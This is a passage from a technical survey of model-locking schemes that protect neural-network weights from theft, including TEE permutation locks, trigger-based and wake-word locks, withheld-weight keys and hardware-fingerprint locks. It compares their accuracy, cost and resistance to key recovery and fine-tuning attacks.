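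The earlier example shows that the arithmetic works. Let $m$ be (2, 5, 1) and the pad (4, −3, 6). Their sum is (6, 2, 7), which the TEE reorders to (7, 6, 2). The GPU multiplies this by the reordered weights (3, 1, 0) and gets 21 + 6 + 0 = 27. The pad alone, multiplied by the true weights (1, 0, 3), gives 4 + 0 + 18 = 22. The TEE subtracts 22 from 27 to get the right answer, 5. The GPU has done the multiplication without receiving the features and weights in their normal order.

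The TEE uses both a pad and a permutation to disguise $m$ because an attacker who sees $m$ enter and the disguised version leave could work out either one if it were used alone. If the TEE only added the pad, the attacker could subtract $m$ from the disguised version to get the pad. If it only reordered the numbers, the attacker could match them up to recover the permutation. When the TEE does both, the attacker can't immediately separate the two changes.

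The TEE has to use a new pad each time. If it used the same one in two passes, the attacker could subtract one disguised result from the other to cancel the pad, then match what remained against the difference between the two inputs. Some schemes reuse precomputed noise to save time. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) treat this reuse as a security flaw.

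**Why put the pad around this multiplication?** The TEE can remove the pad by subtraction only if every operation between adding and removing it is linear, meaning that applying the operation to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Matrix multiplication is linear, but ReLU and normalisation aren't, so the TEE has to add the pad after ReLU and remove it before normalisation.

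Li and colleagues also considered simpler positions for the pad. Adding it to the layer's final output, just before reordering, would achieve nothing, because that output would already have been visible on the GPU. Starting just before the normalisation would be little better, because normalisation roughly preserves the relative sizes of the numbers, and the largest input would usually still be the largest output. Multiplying by $W_n$ is much more thorough, since each of its 4,096 outputs mixes all 14,336 inputs.

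**Why normalise inside the TEE?** The TEE has to remove the pad before normalisation, which leaves it holding $n$ in its normal order. If it passed $n$ to the GPU to finish the step, an attacker could calculate $z$ and compare it with $z\pi$.

TransLinkGuard uses almost the same procedure at each join, with the extra conversion of $y$ from the old order to the new one.

CoreGuard's equations give a slightly weaker guarantee than the name "one-time pad" suggests. A true one-time pad gives perfect secrecy because its numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, which makes every masked value equally likely. In Slalom, Tramèr and Boneh convert the data to whole numbers that wrap around at $2^{24} - 3$ for this reason. CoreGuard uses ordinary addition, so an observer who knows the range of the noise can narrow down the true value. If the noise lies between −10 and 10 and a masked value is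 50, the true value must be between 40 and 60. Larger noise hides more, but adding and then subtracting large numbers loses precision. The permutation provides some extra cover, since an observer doesn't know which number the 50 stands for.

### Accuracy and cost on LLaMA3-8B

In exact arithmetic, an authorised user gets the same results as from the original model, because every $\pi$ cancels out. But a computer rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few digits.

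CoreGuard's tests show how little this matters. Li and colleagues compared the original and locked versions of four language models on four tasks. Eleven of the 16 scores didn't change at all. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

| Task | Original model | Locked model with authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 33.11% | 33.13% |
| Spider (database queries) | 10.67% | 10.67% |
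| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 29.00% | 28.50% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 73.02% | 73.01% |

The half-point drop on PubMedQA is the largest change for any of the four models. It may amount to a single question, because all the PubMedQA scores in the paper are multiples of half a point, as they would be on a test of 200 questions. TransLinkGuard's results are similar, with no change of more than 0.02 points in any test.

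To measure cost, Li and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations inside the TEE and the data that crosses its boundary. For one pass through LLaMA3-8B with 128 tokens, which takes 1.92 trillion operations in total, they got the following:

| Scheme | Operations in the TEE | Share of the model's total | Transfers | Data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreGuard | 4.72 million | 0.000246% | 5 | 20.5 MB |
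| TransLinkGuard | 151 million | 0.0079% | 155 | 636 MB |
| ShadowNet | 503 billion | 26% | 448 | 1.3 GB |
| Second half of the model run inside the TEE | 894 billion | 46.5% | 2 | 1 MB |

The method in the last row is a useful comparison because it hides the same layers that CoreGuard locks. It needs hardly any communication, but the TEE has to do nearly half the model's arithmetic. CoreGuard replaces nearly all of that TEE arithmetic with three extra transfers.

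CoreGuard's authorisation step requires five transfers: the TEE receives $m$, returns the disguised version, receives the product, receives $y$ and returns $z\pi$. Two of the transferred tables have 14,336 columns and take up about 7 MB each. The other three have 4,096 columns and take up about 2 MB each, so the total is about 20 MB. TransLinkGuard repeats the same five transfers at each of the 31 joins, for a total of 155.

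The CoreGuard paper gives TransLinkGuard's share as 0.27%, but 151 million is only 0.0079% of 1.92 trillion. Li and colleagues appear to have divided by the amount of work that a different scheme does in the TEE. TransLinkGuard's own paper reports a comparable 0.0115% for LLaMA2-7B. ShadowNet's 26% is also hard to reconcile with the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who class its disguise as taking little computation to undo. Neither discrepancy affects CoreGuard's own figure, but the computational gap between CoreGuard and TransLinkGuard is much smaller than the published percentages suggest. CoreGuard's clearer improvement is in the number of transfers.

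How much this helps depends on whether the model is reading the prompt or writing the answer. At the transfer rate behind the 1.3-second estimate for ShadowNet, transferring the data for a 128-token prompt would take about 0.02 seconds with CoreGuard and 0.64 with TransLinkGuard, a difference a person waiting for an answer would notice. When the model is writing, each token requires only about 160 KB with CoreGuard and 5 MB with TransLinkGuard, which takes a few milliseconds at most. The number of times transfers interrupt the model then probably matters more than the amount of data. A 100-token answer involves about 500 transfers with CoreGuard and 15,500 with TransLinkGuard.

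### What the operation counts leave out

Li and colleagues did not measure how long either lock takes on a real device. They acknowledge this in both papers and explain that hardware varies too much for a systematic test. They count operations instead because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Operation counts are reasonable for comparing designs, but they predict delay poorly.

The operation count excludes reordering, which is the central task of a permutation lock. Zhou and colleagues describe undoing a permutation as a memory copy with no arithmetic, but copying still takes time, particularly when the numbers go to scattered places in memory. The count may also leave out most of the normalisation, though including it would still give a tiny total. CoreGuard's 4.72 million equals two operations for every number in $m$ and two for every number in $z$, which is too few to mask, unmask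 and normalise them all.

Handling the pad is slower than one would expect from the count. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) reports that masking or unmasking 6 MB of data took roughly 4 milliseconds in a system like Slalom. The image classifiers tested had around 50 MB to process per image. The complete system ran about 10 times slower than an unprotected GPU, even though the GPU did most of the arithmetic. Tramèr and Boneh likewise attribute some of Slalom's masking overhead to extra reading and writing inside the TEE.

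We can use these figures to estimate the delay each lock would add to LLaMA3-8B. For a 128-token prompt, CoreGuard masks about 7 MB and unmasks about 2 MB, which would take about 6 milliseconds at the 2019 rate, or around 26 milliseconds with the transfers. That is a little over 1% of the 1.94 seconds that an NPU needed for a prompt of this length in the FlexServe test. TransLinkGuard does the same work 31 times and would add more than 40%. These estimates are rough because they combine numbers from different machines and leave out the fixed delay at each crossing. Li and colleagues use "negligible" for both locks, which the estimates suggest is plausible for CoreGuard but doubtful for TransLinkGuard.

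The largest omission from Li and colleagues' count is the work of preparing the pad. To remove the pad, the TEE needs $pW_n$, which takes as much work to calculate as the multiplication the TEE gave to the GPU. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a mask is self-defeating if the TEE has to do this calculation during inference. Like Slalom, CoreGuard relies on calculating the pad's effect in advance, either in the TEE or at the model's provider.

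Preparation for 128 tokens takes about 15 billion operations, which is only 0.8% of the model's total but over 3,000 times the work included in the count. If the provider does the preparation, the device needs a supply of finished results. Each token uses up 4,096 numbers, or 16 KB, so a million tokens would need about 16 GB. Tramèr and Boneh note that loading such results quickly takes either a lot of memory or a fast disk. A phone would also need a new delivery whenever it ran out, which makes the model less useful offline.

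The device's own TEE could prepare the pads instead. At the speed of the secure-world processor in the FlexServe test, 0.8% of the work would take about a quarter of a second, which a phone could easily spare while idle. TransLinkGuard uses 31 pads per pass, so preparing them would take more than seven seconds. Using a single authorisation therefore saves more than the published figures show, because it makes fresh pads practical and leaves much less reason to reuse old ones. Memory is still an obstacle, because $W_n$ takes up about 235 MB at four bytes per number, more than a typical TEE's secure memory can hold.

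The best available check on estimates like these comes from ArrowCloak, a related scheme that Wang and colleagues built to disguise weights. They timed it on a machine with Intel SGX, using models such as BERT and GPT-2, and they rate its work inside the TEE as light, like that of TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard. Models protected by ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than the same models run entirely inside the TEE, which is far short of the usual 50-fold figure.

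## What else can serve as the key?

In a permutation lock, the secret is an order of numbers held only in the trusted execution environment (TEE). Researchers have tried many other secrets, including a painting style, a greeting, a patch of nine pixels, a small share of the weights and the timing of a particular graphics chip. Several of these locks work without a TEE, so the owner would depend less on the device maker.

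Software can require a key without being a lock in this sense. KeyObf, for example, checks a credential and does not run without it. This kind of check is separate from the model's arithmetic, so someone who controls the device can try to find and delete it. If they succeed, they have a complete model. A locked model has no such check to delete, because its weights can't compute correctly without the secret.

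### Keys that a model learns to expect

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden reaction to a particular pattern, or trigger, in the input. An attacker might train an image classifier to call any picture with a small yellow square a dog. Some lock designers use the same technique for the opposite purpose and make the pattern a condition for getting the right answer. They train the model on marked examples with correct answers and unmarked examples with wrong ones. Roughly, the owner looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

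$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(k(x)),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, y_{\text{wrong}})\big]
$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $x$ an ordinary input, $k(x)$ the same input with the key applied, and $y$ the correct answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the wrong answers count in training.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use a text prompt as the key to an image model. The owner makes the lock as follows:

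1. The owner shows a few training images to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asks it for painting styles and for objects unrelated to the pictures. From its suggestions the owner picks a key prompt, such as "with oil pastel".
2. An image-editing model called InstructPix2Pix redraws 95% of the training images according to the prompt. These images keep their correct labels.
3. The other 5% stay as they were, but the owner gives them a wrong label. For a classifier, this is an extra class that the task doesn't have.
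4. The owner fine-tunes a public network on the combined set.

To unlock the model, an authorised user puts every new image through the same editor, with the same prompt and settings, before giving it to the model. This means running a second AI model for each input.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 93.94% across four networks and five sets of images. The locked models averaged 92.28% on edited images and 5.72% on ordinary ones, although the figures in the paper's table average closer to 6.0%. Results varied by task. When the key was a baseball added to the background, one network still scored 48.5% on ordinary photographs of pets. On chest X-rays, one model's diagnostic score fell only from 0.84 to 0.70, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The lock was almost complete on a model that outlines objects in street scenes, but the authorised user's score for finding objects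 also fell, from 0.438 to 0.388.

Gao and colleagues then tried to guess the prompt, assuming that the attacker knows which editor the owner used. Guessed prompts, including empty ones and meaningless strings, raised the accuracy of style-locked models on the pet photographs to 62.82% on average. The model apparently responds largely to the traces that the editor leaves in any image it processes, and less to the oil pastel style.

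Adding a LoRA, a common type of adapter, to the editor reduced the average to 6.46%. An attacker with 10 leaked images did better by asking GPT-4V to suggest the prompt, reaching 68.48% without the LoRA and 37.19% with it. So the choice of editor seems to protect the model more than the prompt does. That choice isn't very secret either, since Gao and colleagues suggest downloading the LoRA from a public website, where an attacker could also find it.

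Besides guessing the key, an attacker could try to break a learned lock by fine-tuning the model. Gao and colleagues expect the model to resist this if the attacker lacks the private data, because it learned from such different images. The main paper gives an argument for this but no experiment.

### Wake words for language models

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to language models. It puts the wake words "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of the training questions and keeps their original answers. It leaves the other 10% without wake words and changes their answers to "Sorry, I don't know."

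In this setting, a company fine-tunes a model through another firm's API and worries that someone will steal the API key, the password for using the model. The thief can send questions but, unlike someone attacking an on-device lock, never holds the weights.

Su and colleagues tested six open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini. The models answered nearly every question when given the wake words, but fewer than 5% in most tests without them. The highest rate for an open model without the wake words was 14%, for GLM-4-9B on one set of exam questions. GPT-4o mini refused 99% of multiple-choice questions without them but answered 19% in a medical dialogue test. The paper defines these rates as shares of correct answers, but they must count any answer other than a refusal, because the ordinary models score 100% while getting many questions wrong.

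For authorised users, the models usually lost little accuracy, and some improved. But Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 51% to 36% on one set of English questions.

The choice of wake word strongly affected security. When the secret was the ordinary word "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" unlocked the model almost every time, and even the unrelated word "Spark" worked for a third of the questions. The coined name "SylphicMind" held up better. It resisted "AiryIntellect" and every random guess, but "EtherealMind" unlocked the model 99.8% of the time. The model seems to have learned roughly what the secret means instead of its exact spelling, so the secret is much easier to guess than the number of possible strings would suggest.

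Identity Lock is also closer to a credential check than it looks, although the check is inside the weights. The model keeps the ability to answer the questions but has learned to refuse when the greeting is missing. Someone with the weights might be able to undo this by fine-tuning the model on a modest number of questions with real answers. Su and colleagues had no reason to test this, since in their threat model the weights stay with the provider.

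### Working out the trigger from the weights

In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) do consider a thief who has the weights. Their trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel patch, which they propose to generate from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. In training, images with the patch keep their correct labels, while images without it get a random wrong label.

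On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a locked ResNet-18, which is a small image classifier, scored 94.13% with the trigger and 6.02% without it. The unprotected network scored 94.23%. Guessing would give 10%, and the locked model does worse than that because its training discourages the right answer. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the locked network still scored 13.74% without the trigger, far above the 1% expected from guessing. Locking also reduced the authorised user's accuracy more than on CIFAR-10, from 76.35% to 69.90%.

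Small patches worked poorly as triggers in Gao and colleagues' tests, where one network scored over 90% without them. The difference from Authority Backdoor probably comes from the training. ModelLock relabels only 5% of the images, so a network can learn to recognise the pictures and ignore a patch. Authority Backdoor can penalise this by using $\lambda$ to give the unmarked images extra weight in training.

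Passport schemes such as CHIP also require a secret input, but they build the condition into a layer inside the network, which works properly only with the right "passport". In Yang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a passport model scored 90.89% with its passport and 10.12% without it.

Yang and colleagues then attacked their own lock. The attacker doesn't know what the trigger looks like or where it goes, so he starts with a blank mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ and pastes them onto each image:

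$$
x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the calculation happens separately at each pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The attacker adjusts the mask and the pattern until the stolen model classifies as many labelled images correctly as possible, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. This is ordinary training, except that it changes the input instead of the weights.

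The reconstructed trigger restored ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.26%, slightly more than the genuine trigger did, though the paper's text gives 91.84%. The attack also worked almost completely on CIFAR-100 and on traffic signs. It was much weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with more classes, where the reconstructed trigger gave 14% accuracy and the genuine one gave 53%. Yang and colleagues appear to have fitted the trigger on test images, which helps the attacker, but a pattern of a few pixels can hold little information about the answers.

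#### The certified defence

To stop this attack, Yang and colleagues turn to randomised smoothing. They add random noise to the training images, and when the model is in use they have it classify many noisy copies of each image and take a majority vote. A small change to the image can't alter the outcome of a lopsided vote. The method guarantees the same answer for any change smaller than

$$
R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)
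$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise, and $p_A$ is a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.99$, $R$ is about 2.1. If the model gives a wrong answer to an unmarked image, no trigger smaller than $R$ can correct it.

These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Images | Unprotected model | With the real trigger | Without a trigger | With a reconstructed trigger |
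|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| Traffic signs | 99.06% | 62.75% | 14.64% | 14.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.27% | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |

The noise stopped the reconstructed triggers from helping, but it also reduced accuracy for authorised users. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 18.52% for an authorised user and 12.18% for an unauthorised one, so the lock destroyed most of the accuracy it was meant to protect. Yang and colleagues describe the loss of utility as modest, which is hard to accept for any row of this table.

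The certificate also rules out only small triggers, and doesn't establish how hard it is to find a larger one. The genuine trigger changes wrong answers into right ones, so it must be a larger change than $R$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels can change an image by up to $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2, which is well above 2.1. The paper is also unclear on whether the attacker searched for a new trigger against the noisy model or reused the trigger from the old one. Reusing the old trigger would be a much weaker test.

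Yang and colleagues gave one version of the model extra training against fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on 100 clean images for 10 rounds. The model stayed locked. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a serious thief would have far more than 100. When Yang and colleagues plotted how the locked network represents unmarked images internally, the classes overlapped heavily but remained faintly visible. They take this to mean that the network has learned the useful features and lacks only the signal to separate them. If they are right, those features are what a thief would need for fine-tuning.

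### Weights that the owner holds back

An owner can also remove some of the weights and treat them as the key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, define such a key as a finite set of index-value pairs:

$$
\kappa = \{(i, v_i) \mid i \in S,\; v_i \in \mathbb{R}\}, \qquad S \subseteq \{1, \dots, d\}
$$

The model has $d$ weights, $S$ lists the positions of the protected ones, and $v_i$ is the original value at position $i$. Suppose a model has four weights, (0.1, −2.3, 0.4, 0.2), and the owner protects the second. The key is {(2, −2.3)} and the locked model is (0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.2). Unlocking writes −2.3 back into position 2. Only the values are secret, because anyone can see where the zeros are.

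In Wang and colleagues' scheme, AdaLoc, the owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and withholds the top 5% as the key. This needs no training or data. Removing the key reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 1.2%. It reduced the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 87.2% to 25.3% on sorting news stories into four topics. Both reduced accuracies are close to those of random guessing.

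AdaLoc's main purpose is to let the owner update the model without breaking the lock. With an ordinary lock, later fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, and the network may learn to work without the weights that the lock removes. AdaLoc freezes every weight outside the key. To teach the model a new task, the owner restores the key, trains only those weights, and removes them again. The key's weights change in value but not in position, so customers need a new key but not a new copy of the whole model.

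To test this, Wang and colleagues locked networks trained on handwritten digits and then adapted them to other images. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% |

AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker are earlier locks that also keep a small set of correct weights secret. Updating the models made those secrets almost useless. Training only the key generally reduced AdaLoc's accuracy only slightly on images, but by more on some language tasks. On a set of tweets, DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 66.2% when Wang and colleagues trained only the key, and 74.5% when they trained every weight.

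This table is good evidence that an owner can update a model locked with AdaLoc. It is weaker evidence about theft, because the owner chose to leave the other 95% of the neurons unchanged and a thief has no reason to do that. Fine-tuning the whole network on plenty of data broke the three older locks, and a thief can fine-tune a model locked with AdaLoc in the same way.

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker with 20% of the training data, who recovered 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. These figures seem lower than what an attacker could achieve. For CIFAR-10, 20% of the training data is 10,000 labelled images, and the attacker could probably beat 26.6% by ignoring the stolen weights and using those images to fine-tune the public network that the owner started from.

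An index-value key also grows with the model. If 5% of the neurons hold about 5% of the weights, the key for an eight-billion-parameter model contains 400 million values, or about 800 MB at 16 bits each. Wang and colleagues put the typical secure memory for a trusted application at about 10 MB. CoreGuard's permutation needs only a few kilobytes. Wang and colleagues leave generative models for future work and warn that these models' abilities may be spread more widely across the weights, which could make the key less effective.

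### Removing the strongest patterns

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, withhold much less, by removing patterns that run through a whole matrix instead of individual weights. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$
W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^T + \dots
$$

Each pattern is a column of numbers, $u$, multiplied by a row, $v^T$, and the patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest by their strength, $\sigma$. LoREnc removes the first four patterns from each protected matrix and ships the remainder, $\tilde{W} = W - L$, where $L$ is the low-rank component made up of those four patterns. Removing any other four patterns in this sum would change the matrix less. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the four patterns take up about 33,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the original 16.8 million.

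The owner hides the missing part in the adapters that customers need for their tasks. A LoRA adapter is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, which the computer adds to $W$. LoREnc works as follows:

1. The owner adds $L$ to the adapter, so that $\tilde{W}$ and the enlarged adapter together equal $W + BA$.
2. The owner splits the strongest patterns off the enlarged adapter. They become the key, $K_B K_A$, which Ahn and colleagues assume a TEE protects.
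3. The owner multiplies the two parts of the remaining adapter by a random rotation and its inverse. Their product stays the same, but the adapter no longer has the tell-tale structure of a decomposition.

When an authorised user runs the model, the three parts add up to the original:

$$
\tilde{W} + B'A' + K_B K_A = W + BA
$$

LoREnc requires no training. In Ahn and colleagues' test on a Samsung phone, it added 0.22% to the running time of one section of an image generator. They do not explain how the GPU would use the key without letting the phone's owner read it. Anyone who obtained the key and the other two parts could add them together and keep the finished model.

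Without the key, the lock disables a model thoroughly. Llama 3's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 8,793, and GPT-2 produced little besides quotation marks. Sana, a compact image generator, still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes with four patterns missing, and stopped doing so only when 16 were removed.

The fine-tuning test is more informative. Ahn and colleagues took the locked version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, another image generator, and fine-tuned it as an attacker would, making one pass through each of several data sets of different sizes. They measured success by CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. The unprotected model scored 0.267.

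| Attacker's training samples | CLIP score with LoREnc | CLIP score with NNSplitter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.240 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.267 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.267 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.251 |

LoREnc clearly did better than NNSplitter, which failed completely after 1,000 samples. Ahn and colleagues say that performance remained far below the original even with 100,000 samples. But after a single pass through that data, the score had regained about three quarters of what it lost to the lock and was still rising. Removing 64 patterns instead of four limited the score to 0.187 but made the phone test 28% slower. LoREnc therefore makes theft harder, but how much harder depends on how much data the thief has.

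### A chip that holds the key

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from CoreGuard's) stores the secret key in tamper-proof memory on the AI chip itself. A small added circuit shuffles some of the numbers passing through the chip in an order set by the key. The chip then serves as a licence to run any model that the owner has locked to that key.

LLA is another permutation lock, but it applies to only one transformer block. A language model's quality depends heavily on a few abnormally large internal values, called outliers. Li and colleagues find the first block where these outliers appear and select the neurons in its feed-forward part that contribute most to them.

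Shuffling these neurons alone would be risky. An attacker could work out which few matter most and try all their possible orders. So LLA first mixes the values with a rotation, $R$, that spreads the outliers evenly. In the simplest case, a rotation replaces two values $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which turns 10 and 0 into 7.07 and 7.07. No single value stands out any more. The feed-forward block then computes

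$$
n = \text{act}(y\tilde{W}_m)\, R\, K\, \tilde{W}_n, \qquad \tilde{W}_m = W_m P, \quad \tilde{W}_n = K^T R^T P^T W_n
$$

Here "act" is the block's non-linear step, such as ReLU. The permutation $P$ moves the selected neurons to the front, and $K$ is the secret shuffle. The software carries out $R$, and the chip's circuit applies $K$ to groups of 16 values. Every added matrix cancels if the key is right, but a wrong key gives a $K$ that doesn't match the $K^T$ the owner has built into the weights.

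The owner doesn't have to retrain the model. The key for a lock on 2,048 neurons is 7,168 bits, which is under a kilobyte, and the lock adds less than 0.1% to the model's arithmetic. Li and colleagues tested the lock on four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and found them unusable with a wrong key in every configuration. HPNN, an older scheme that flips the signs of selected values, hardly affected the same models in most configurations.

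They then tried to recover the key. The attacker had all the weights and could compare the stolen model's outputs with those of a working copy. With 256 protected neurons, the best attack returned up to 86% of them to their original positions, but with 8,192 it returned at most 38%. When Li and colleagues used sign flips instead of a shuffle, the attack recovered the entire key for one model in some settings. The shuffle is evidently much stronger, but each attack ran for only two hours on one GPU, and a determined thief could run it for weeks.

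A thief may not need the key. LLA leaves all but one block readable, so he only has to replace that block, as he would with DarkneTZ. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the model to compensate for a wrong key could take more resources than training from scratch, but they report no experiment on this. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power could use distillation to replace the protected block. The lock is also less effective on very small models, because they lack strong outliers.

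### Using the quirks of existing chips

LLA needs a chip with a new circuit. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, look for keys in hardware that already exists. Their "hard" locks scramble the weights with a fingerprint of the authorised device. They propose three:

- **Clock fingerprint:** the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to repeat a series of additions. Cards built on the same chip design can share it.
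- **Finite-precision fingerprint:** the pattern of tiny rounding errors in a calculation, which varies with the GPU model and the software version.
- **Memory fingerprint:** the state of certain memory cells when the GPU powers on, which can identify an individual device.

A clock fingerprint contains at most 20 bits, which allows about a million values. If the owner uses it to seed a random shuffle of the weights, the shuffle is no harder to guess than the fingerprint, however many shuffles are possible. An attacker can generate and test the shuffle for each fingerprint, which would take about 12 days at one second per attempt.

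Clifford and colleagues try to slow down each attempt to guess the key. If the owner simply encrypts the weights, a wrong key produces evenly distributed numbers that look nothing like weights, so a quick statistical test shows that the key is wrong. Clifford and colleagues therefore convert the weights to an even distribution before encrypting them and reverse the conversion after decryption. A wrong key then produces plausible but useless weights, so the attacker has to run the model to find out whether the key works.

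These locks are not meant to stop the owner of an authorised device. The device unscrambles the weights as it loads them, and the unlocked model then sits in ordinary memory. The locks are more useful against someone who has stolen the file but has no suitable hardware. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

Their "soft" locks are milder still. The owner fine-tunes the model so that it fails if someone compresses it, either by deleting small weights or by storing the weights less precisely:

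$$
\mathcal{L}(f(x, p_1), y) + \lambda\big(\epsilon - \mathcal{L}(f(x, p_2), y)\big)^2
$$

The first term rewards good answers at the authorised level of compression, $p_1$. The second pushes the error at the unauthorised level, $p_2$, towards a high target, $\epsilon$. A ResNet-18 locked this way kept its 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in normal use and dropped to about 10% when a quarter of its weights were removed. But the lock failed to separate two 8-bit number formats, and even authorised accuracy fell to 47%.

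Retraining restored only some of these models. Image models locked against 50% deletion mostly regained their accuracy within about five rounds of training, while those locked at 5% or 25% did not fully recover. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy. A thief can also leave the model uncompressed, or imitate the authorised hardware in software. For OPT-2.7B, a language model from Meta, imitation made reading a prompt about 1.9 times slower, which is inconvenient but unlikely to deter a thief.

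### Retraining, shared keys and language models

The schemes differ a good deal in what they require from the owner and in how much testing they have had on language models:

| Lock | Training needed to make it | What one leaked key opens | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelLock | Fine-tuning | Every copy of the model | None |
| Identity Lock | Fine-tuning | The model, for anyone with API access | Six with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini |
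| Authority Backdoor | Full training | Every copy trained on that trigger | None |
| AdaLoc | None | Every copy of that version | BERT and similar models |
| LoREnc | None | The model with that adapter | GPT-2 and Llama 3 |
| LLA | None | Every model locked to that key | Four with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Hard hardware lock | None | Every copy locked to that fingerprint | None |
| Soft hardware lock | Fine-tuning | It has no key | BERT |

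ModelLock and Identity Lock only change the training data, so they add little work for a company that was going to fine-tune its model anyway. Fine-tuning is less convenient for a company that wants different customers to have different keys. The problem is worse with Authority Backdoor, because the owner must either train a separate model for each device's fingerprint or let devices share a trigger, which no longer ties the model to one device. LoREnc and LLA avoid the problem because the owner can make a new lock with some matrix arithmetic.

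If one authorised user shares a prompt, a greeting or a list of weights, everyone with the same copy of the model can unlock it. Deriving a trigger from a unique chip does not make it safer, because the trigger reaches the model as nine pixels, which anybody with one marked image can copy. Most of the model never changes under AdaLoc, so a leaked key still opens the old version after the owner issues a new key. LLA's key should be harder to share because it stays inside the chip, but anyone who extracts it can also open every other model that the owner has locked with it.

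The papers on Identity Lock, LLA and LoREnc don't report what happens when a thief fine-tunes a locked language model with billions of parameters. Identity Lock was tested on the widest range of models, but its attacker never gets the weights. LLA's attacker gets the weights and tries to recover the key, but doesn't fine-tune. Ahn and colleagues fine-tune a model locked with LoREnc, but it is an image generator, and for Llama 3 they report only how badly the locked model predicts text. The TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard papers both report fine-tuning attacks on locked language models of that size.

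## What does unauthorised inference accuracy measure?

Unauthorised inference accuracy is the share of a task's questions that a locked model gets right when someone runs it without the authorisation step. It tests the lock against the simplest attack, in which a thief runs the model without training it or trying to find the secret. Most papers on locks report this figure or a similar one, and it is usually very low.

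### Three accuracies and two differences

A low figure means little by itself, because an owner could get one by ruining the model for everybody. Readers also need the accuracy of the locked model with authorisation, and the accuracy of the original model before anyone locked it. Clifford and colleagues, whose locks tie models to particular hardware, combine the three accuracies into two differences:

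$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{orig}} &= Acc_{\text{original}} - Acc^{\text{locked}}_{\text{authorised}} \\
\Delta_{\text{lock}} &= Acc^{\text{locked}}_{\text{authorised}} - Acc^{\text{locked}}_{\text{unauthorised}}
\end{aligned}
$$

$\Delta_{\text{orig}}$ is the accuracy that a legitimate user loses because of the lock, and it should be small. $\Delta_{\text{lock}}$ is the gap in accuracy between authorised and unauthorised use, and it should be large. In one test, an image classifier called ResNet-50 scored 78% on CIFAR-100 before locking. The locked version scored 69% in authorised use and 6% in unauthorised use, which in this test meant running the model after deleting 5% of its weights. $\Delta_{\text{orig}}$ was therefore 9 percentage points and $\Delta_{\text{lock}}$ was 63.

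The two differences add up to the total drop from the original model to the unauthorised one, which is 72 points here. Reporting only the total treats the customer's 9-point loss as part of the lock's strength.

Neither formula specifies how large a loss is acceptable or how wide a gap is enough. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-Only-One*, set both limits in advance. Their method protects data instead of weights, by altering images so that only one chosen model can still recognise them, but the same conditions work for a lock:

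$$
\Delta_{\text{orig}} \le \rho, \qquad \Delta_{\text{lock}} > \gamma
$$

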